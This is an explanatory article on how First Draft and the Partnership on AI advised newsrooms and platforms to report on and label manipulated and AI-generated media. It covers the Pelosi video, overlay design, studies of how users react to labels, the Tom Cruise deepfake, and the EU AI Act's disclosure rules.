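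Participants disagreed about whether news stories should embed the altered video. Some thought embedding it had helped the lie spread. Others argued that the public needed to see both versions as a "teaching moment". As a compromise, First Draft recommended using selected clips or stills, with text or graphics over them, and not embedding or linking to the original post. This lets readers see the evidence without sending them to the hoaxer's page.

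The other dispute was over The Daily Beast's decision to name the man who made the video. Participants saw some value in showing that ordinary individuals, and not only governments, can spread disinformation. They weighed this against the harm to a private citizen, which might be out of proportion to what he had done. First Draft left the question open in its recommendations. But a newsroom could make the educational point without naming him, so it needs another reason to publish the name, such as a link to a campaign.

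Kwan's *Responsible Reporting* guide, published that October, repeats the recommendations almost word for word. It also recommends explaining why a claim is false before repeating it, and not mocking people who believed it. But it leaves out the sessions' useful advice that newsrooms should tell audiences how they knew a video was altered, as well as what someone had done to it.

### Wording and headlines

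Kwan preferred words such as "altered" to "fake", partly because "fake" could confuse readers and partly because people need an explanation to replace the falsehood. Saying the Pelosi video was "slowed down" explains why she sounded drunk, which calling it "false" does not.

For many readers, the headline matters more than the article. Kwan cited a 2016 study estimating that nobody clicks on 59% of the links mentioned on Twitter. She advised against the headline "'Drunk' Nancy Pelosi Video is Actually Edited Footage", because readers may remember the link between "drunk" and "Pelosi" and forget the correction. She suggested "A Manipulated Video of Nancy Pelosi is Spreading on Social Media" instead.

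That version avoids the accusation but omits what happened. Another of Kwan's suggestions, "Video of Nancy Pelosi speech is slowed down", is better because it explains how the video was altered. The psychology behind the advice is less certain than the guide implies. By 2021, First Draft's own reading list included an article on the difficulty of measuring the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens a false belief.

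The Washington Post tried to standardise the vocabulary in 2019. Its guide has three classes of manipulated video, with two types in each.

| Class | Type | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Misrepresentation | Unaltered footage with a false account of what it shows |
| Missing context | Isolation | A short clip that misleads without the rest of the recording |
| Deceptive editing | Omission | A video with important parts cut out |
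| Deceptive editing | Splicing | Separate recordings joined to tell a false story |
| Malicious transformation | Doctoring | Changes to the pictures, sound or speed |
| Malicious transformation | Fabrication | Fake footage made with AI, including deepfakes |

The Pelosi video is an example of doctoring. For a newsroom, these types are more specific than First Draft's seven, which cover all kinds of content, not only video. However, calling a video "malicious" asserts a motive, which First Draft considered nearly impossible to verify.

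Glenn Kessler, editor of the Post's Fact Checker column, discussed the guide in First Draft's *What's behind the Washington Post's guide to manipulated video*. His team spent five or six months on it and hoped that other newsrooms, YouTube, Google and Facebook would adopt the terms. Asked whether audiences would know what "doctored" meant, he replied, "I hope so!" The Post's copy editors had gone over the wording carefully, but nobody had tested it on audiences.

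### Links and overlays

A link can send readers to a falsehood and raise its position in search results. Leaving the link out may not help much. When The New York Times reported on a parody website about Joe Biden, it printed the address without linking to it, but searches for the site still jumped the next day. Kwan suggested a "no-follow" link, which works normally for readers but carries an instruction for search engines to ignore it when ranking the linked page.

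First Draft recommended that newsrooms mark misleading pictures in their stories with an overlay, which is a graphic or text placed on top of the image. In 2020 it studied how more than 80 organisations marked such images, reviewed research on psychology and warning design, and drew up seven principles. The table is based on First Draft's *Overlays*.

| Principle | Failure or risk behind it | Advice |
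|---|---|---|
| Watermark the whole image | Overlays by The Washington Post and the BBC left part of the image clear, so anyone could crop them out | Cover everything, then test by cropping |
| Prevent forgery | Someone put new text on a World Health Organization graphic with a plain blue background | Use patterns, textures and custom illustrations |
| Make the warning noticeable | Readers may absorb the falsehood first | Put the warning on the left, and blur or grey the image |
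| Avoid a judgmental tone | Readers may have believed or shared the image | Use a neutral colour, not red or crosses |
| Give context | The image may circulate without the article | Add the newsroom's name, the date and the reason for the overlay |
| Make it accessible | Some readers have impaired vision | Check contrast and legibility |
| Let people verify it | A forger can copy a newsroom's style | Link to the article or to a searchable database |

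An editor following these principles would show a still of Pelosi under a full watermark, with a note on the left that someone had slowed the video down.

Some of the principles conflict. First Draft acknowledges that intricate patterns, which make forgery harder, can also make text less legible. A neutral colour is gentler on readers but probably easier to miss. First Draft marked false images with red during the 2019 British election but later avoided the colour. Even a prominent notice can fail. In *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, Pfefferkorn describes how the television host Chris Cuomo fell for a deepfake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that was clearly labelled as AI.

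The last principle also depends on a newsroom's records surviving. First Draft recommended decentralised storage because an organisation could cease to exist. First Draft closed in 2022, and the Internet Archive now hosts its website.

### Training and its reach

First Draft taught these procedures in free courses and webinars in several languages. It also translated some of its guides, including Kwan's, which came out in French as *Journalisme responsable dans une ère de désordre informationnel* in November 2019. A ten-part course on vaccine misinformation, which ran from February to April 2021, included sessions on verifying images, avoiding amplification and publishing responsibly. Participants could choose which sessions to take and follow them with live interpretation.

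Wardle thought that universities were neglecting these skills. She told the ISOJ audience about a former student at Columbia who emailed her the day after the 2016 Pulse nightclub shooting. The student admitted to never really listening in class, but now worked on the *Miami Herald*'s breaking news desk, had to verify footage from the nightclub, and wanted all of Wardle's notes.

The main figure for reach, Wardle's total of more than 10,000 people, includes people who were not journalists and does not show how many learned to check a video. No published evaluation appears to have tested whether journalists verified footage more accurately or amplified fewer falsehoods after the training. Wardle announced a randomised trial in 2020, but it was for the text-message course for the public, and the research First Draft commissioned on CrossCheck was about the effect of CrossCheck's debunks.

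## Labelling manipulated and AI-generated media

A newsroom can put an overlay on a picture in its own story, but only the platform can attach a notice to the original post. First Draft's advice to platforms covered two kinds of notice. A warning label marks a post as false, manipulated or out of context. An AI disclosure label marks content made or altered with AI, whether or not it misleads. The slowed video of Nancy Pelosi would qualify only for a warning label because it was made without AI. A harmless AI portrait would qualify only for a disclosure label.

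### The work with the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI brings together technology companies, news organisations, civil society groups and academic researchers. Foundations and companies fund it, and it treats the main corporate contributions as general support so that donors can't steer particular programmes.

The Partnership on AI's work with First Draft grew out of a workshop it held with the BBC and WITNESS in May 2019, a week after the Pelosi video went viral. Leibowicz's *PAI and First Draft launch Research Fellowship on media manipulation* lists First Draft among the participants. Technology companies and news organisations discussed what to do about genuine footage altered to deceive, and one group drafted a typology of video manipulations. The Partnership and First Draft then advertised a joint fellowship to study how to tell the public that a video had been altered.

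In March 2020 the Partnership on AI announced Emily Saltz as the fellow. At The New York Times she had led user experience for the News Provenance Project, where she studied how people judge news photographs in their feeds. She was to survey existing labels, design new ones and test them on audiences.

First Draft's formal role seems to have been limited. It took part in the workshop, shared the fellowship and supplied co-authors, while Saltz worked within the Partnership's own AI and media programme. The Partnership's AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee commented on some of the team's later research, but it is unclear whether First Draft had a seat on it.

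### What a warning label has to do

In June 2020, Saltz and colleagues published twelve design principles that draw on hundreds of studies and on interviews with people in the industry. The principles mix research findings with ideas nobody had yet tried on a platform. The team acknowledged that much of the research took place in artificial settings.

A label has to be noticeable without drawing attention to the falsehood. Research had found that a correction works best when people see it with the false claim, and much less well if they see it later. It had also found that pictures are easier to remember than words, and that a false claim can keep influencing people after a correction. But a prominent label may make users notice a post they would have scrolled past. Saltz and colleagues suggested highlighting the label only when someone lingers on the post, or showing the picture smaller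 or in grey. They also suggested covering the picture, although a cover can make people curious enough to click. If a post threatened someone's physical safety, they thought removing it or showing it to fewer people might be better than any label.

The team considered perhaps the most profound challenge to be the implied truth effect, the tendency to believe unlabelled content more when other content carries warnings. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had observed it with news headlines. Suppose a feed contains 100 posts, 40 of them false, and fact-checkers label ten of the false ones. Of the 90 unlabelled posts, 60 are true, so the chance that an unlabelled post is true has risen only from 60% to 67%. A reader who assumes the fact-checkers have checked every post will believe all 90.

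Many people do seem to assume something like this. Saltz, Barari and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,207 Americans for *Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood* and found that 40% thought platforms checked most or all content, while another 17.5% were not sure. The design principles raise the possibility of marking everything else "unchecked" by default, but a notice on almost every post would soon be easy to ignore.

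Readers may also distrust whoever applies the label. According to the research behind the principles, people care more about a fact-checker's trustworthiness than its expertise. The team therefore proposed showing users corrections from sources they already follow, such as a favourite YouTuber. This could work for some people, but others follow the source that misled them. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the team's advice to use consistent labels across platforms. The evidence on wording was more direct. A 2019 study found that the tag "Rated False" reduced belief in a headline more than "Disputed" did.

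A label that says only "manipulated" gives viewers little idea of what was changed. In one study, people recognised only 60% of doctored photographs and found the altered area only 45% of the time. Showing the original alongside may not help, because people often miss large differences between two pictures. The proposed remedy was to mark the altered areas and explain the manipulation.

Labels will sometimes be wrong. Safiya Noble, a professor at UCLA, objected when Instagram marked her post related to Black Lives Matter as "Partly False Information". Saltz and colleagues wanted platforms to offer a quick appeal, name whoever made the decision and tell users if software made it without human review. These proposals rest more on fairness than on experimental evidence, but what users told the team soon afterwards supports them.

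### What users thought of the labels

*Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms* (Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle, 2020) describes two studies of Americans who regularly used at least one unreliable news source. In the first, 15 people in hour-long interviews compared labels from Reddit, Instagram and Twitter on a doctored photograph of a shark on a flooded highway, then discussed how platforms should treat five other misleading images and videos.

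The second study lasted 11 days and had 23 different participants. For a week they recorded images and videos that provoked a strong reaction or carried a platform's label. They submitted 121 items, only 14 of which had labels. They then sketched a better design for a platform of their choice.

Eight of the 15 people interviewed thought platforms had a responsibility to be clear about what was true or false. The other seven found labelling judgmental and paternalistic, and some of the criticism was about political bias. Several participants thought covering a picture was especially offensive. But some of those who favoured labels wanted stronger ones for more harmful pictures, such as a doctored photograph that seemed to show a Gates "Center for Global Human Population Reduction".

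One woman had received two labels from Facebook that she considered mistakes. The first was on a meme she thought was obviously a joke. The second was on a false picture she had shared with the comment "this is why you need to fact-check". She deleted both posts and trusted Facebook's labels less afterwards. The second case is difficult for any system that matches copies of an image, because her post wasn't false even though it included a false picture.

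Before they kept their diaries, 13 of the 23 participants worried about cropping, and nine about photoshopped pictures and deepfakes. But in the diaries, they complained most often about media in a false context, or accurate media that someone had dismissed as false. In the final exercise, nine people sketched better fact-checks and six better filters, while only two concentrated on appeals.

These studies are good evidence of why some people resent labels, but they do not show how many do, because the team deliberately recruited people who read unreliable sites, and eight of the 15 interviewees were Republicans. The studies also did not measure whether a label changed what anyone believed. The Partnership on AI's *Labeling Misinformation Isn't Enough* describes one participant who belonged to a Facebook group that mocked the labels. He took a label on a misleading COVID-19 statistic as further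 evidence that the media were exaggerating the disease, though he may have thought so already.

The 2021 survey gives a better idea of how widespread the division was, because its sample matched the American population on gender, age and income. Republicans supported platform action against misinformation much less than Democrats did. Republicans opposed labels, removal and reduced distribution about equally, which suggests that many people objected to platforms intervening at all. A gentler label design probably wouldn't change their minds. In both parties, people who had seen labels they thought appropriate were more supportive, but they may have thought the labels appropriate because they already approved of labelling.

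*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fact-checkers' warnings generally reduced belief in false content, even among people inclined to think the warnings biased. Platforms could have used their own data to settle much of the question of whether labels work. Facebook announced that 95% of the time, people who saw its COVID-19 warnings did not go on to view the content, but it did not explain its methods or give figures on belief. The Partnership asked platforms to give researchers archives of labelled and removed posts. First Draft said in *Misinformation markers* that it planned to work with the Partnership on common designs and measures.

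### Labels that disclose AI

In May 2021 First Draft published two articles on labelling content made or altered with AI. The first surveyed how people were already labelling it, and the second discussed what could go wrong with labelling. *AI Labels*, the collection of examples behind the survey, has 13 entries, including one for content with no label. The table shows nine of the other 12.

| Label | Advantage | Weakness |
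|---|---|---|
| Overlay on the picture | Travels with the file | Easy to crop out if it is small |
| Tag naming the app's filter | The app adds it | Lost when someone saves the clip and posts it elsewhere |
| AI byline | Makes AI's involvement explicit | Can hide the work of human editors |
| Notice before the clip | Viewers know from the start | Easy to skip or cut off |
| Reveal after the clip | Surprise adds emphasis | Viewers may share the clip before they reach it |
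| Interruption during the clip | Harder to remove | Leaves stretches without a label |
| Original alongside the altered version | Viewers can compare them | The original may not be available |
| Username | Fairly visible | Further detail is in the account's bio, a click away |
| Comments by other users | Can help when the creator discloses nothing | Commenters may be wrong |

The second article, *There are lots of ways to label AI content* by Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz, consists mostly of questions. The first is how much AI has to be involved before a label is necessary. Phones already used AI to complete sentences and adjust the lighting in portraits, so a rule covering every use would require labels on nearly everything. Twitter's narrower policy considered whether media was synthetic or manipulated, whether someone had shared it deceptively and whether it could cause harm. Assessing deception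 meant judging intent, a problem First Draft had struggled with in its definition of disinformation.

It also matters who applies the label. A creator knows how the clip was made but may lie, whereas a platform or fact-checker who labels it later needs evidence. Detection software may not be enough, since a precise-looking score can give people false confidence that a clip is fake. People can also remove or forge labels. A deepfake warning on a genuine video would make it easier for the person in it to dismiss it as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Shane and colleagues also worried about an "implied un-manipulated effect", in which people take unlabelled media to be unaltered. At the time, they were extrapolating from the research on headlines.

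### The Tom Cruise deepfake

A very realistic deepfake of Tom Cruise, which spread in March 2021, shows how these problems arise even when the creator is honest. In *From deepfakes to TikTok filters*, Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz (2021) point out that the creator posted it under the name "deeptomcruise", which disclosed the manipulation to anyone who read the name and knew the word "deepfake". Many people were still shocked, and they admit that the disclosure was easy to miss.

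If a fan saves the clip and posts it from another account, the original username no longer appears beside it unless it is also in the picture. A viewer who recognises the clip can explain in the comments, but this depends on enough people seeing the post, and other commenters may insist that the clip is real. A news outlet could add a large warning across the picture before showing it. The warning would survive reposting better, but it would cover some of what the outlet wanted to show.

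No one disputed that the Cruise clip met the threshold for a label, because it was plainly a deepfake and its creator said so. A genuine video of Cruise with AI-adjusted lighting would be harder to classify. If it carried the same label as the deepfake, viewers might conclude that he had never been where it was filmed.

### Do AI labels change what people believe?

Wittenberg and colleagues tested such labels in two online experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had no label, and the others had a small banner under the image. Participants reported how likely they were to share the post or otherwise engage with it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claims.

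The first experiment, with 3,223 people, used wording based on platforms' existing labels and policies. The second, with 4,356, combined a statement about how the image was made with a warning that it could mislead. The table gives some of the effects on belief, compared with no label, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers varied).

| Experiment | Label | Change in belief |
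|---|---|---|
| First | AI-generated | −0.14 |
| First | False | −0.23 |
| First | Manipulated | −0.27 |
| Second | Altered, and could mislead | −0.28 |
| Second | AI-generated, and could mislead | −0.34 |

These effects are modest. If answers follow a bell curve, a change of −0.14 moves a typical person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile, and −0.34 moves them to about the 37th. The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on willingness to share in either experiment, but in the first, the three labels that did not mention AI reduced it. To slow the spread of a misleading image, a platform should therefore tell users that the image is misleading, not only that AI made it.

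Every image in the experiments was misleading, so the lower belief was an improvement, but it might not be with accurate content. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI labels reduced people's trust in both true and false headlines, because people assumed that AI had invented the whole story. This supports First Draft's concern about the threshold for labelling, since a label on every trace of AI could make people doubt things that are true.

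Some participants said they had missed the banner at first, and a busy feed would probably make this noticeability problem worse. Shane and colleagues' "un-manipulated" effect, in which labels on some AI images make the rest seem authentic, remains plausible, but the experiments could not test it because each person saw only one post.

### How platforms apply them

That untested effect matters a great deal because platforms label only some AI content. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit Indicator published in March 2026, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67%. YouTube labelled roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Most of the platforms had improved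 since Indicator's 2025 audit, when the five together labelled 169 of 516 posts.

The labels depend largely on metadata that the AI tool writes into the file and the platform is supposed to read. *AI disclosure on social media*, by IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they weren't checking the field that Meta used. Ordinary handling can also destroy the metadata. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that cropping a video, or saving it to his laptop before uploading it elsewhere, was enough. Shane and colleagues had asked how easily someone could remove a label, and these findings show that people can do it by accident.

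The audits tested ordinary AI content from well-known companies, which should be the easiest kind to label. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds no metadata. Wardle, by then at Cornell University, told Indicator that researchers and regulators should keep auditing the platforms, because launching a labelling system does not prove that it works.

### From voluntary labels to law

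The Partnership on AI published a voluntary framework for responsible practices with synthetic media in 2023, the year after First Draft closed. TikTok, WITNESS and others later described how they had applied it.

In 2021 Shane and colleagues noted that the European Union might require people to disclose AI content, and it now does. The disclosure rules in Article 50 of its AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose this to the people who see it. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* notes that the disclosure duty falls on advertisers, agencies and media outlets, among others.

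Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The duty to disclose deepfakes was not delayed, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. A code of practice explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the legal duties apply even to those who don't sign, as DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* points out.

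The Commission's guidelines of July 2026 deal with part of the threshold problem. European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* summarises the test as whether, in context, the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The subject need not be a real person, as long as such a person could plausibly exist. First Draft was interested in whether people are likely to be misled, and this test is closer to that interest than labelling every use of AI would be. Two people may still disagree about what a viewer would take for real.

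Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that these rules do not cover deepfakes made before that date, so the 2021 Tom Cruise clip needs no label. A professional who made a similar clip for a European audience today would have to disclose that it was a deepfake, and a username that many viewers missed might not be clear enough. The duty would generally not apply to a fan who reposted the clip for fun, even if the label had disappeared, or to someone who slowed down a politician's speech in an ordinary video editor.
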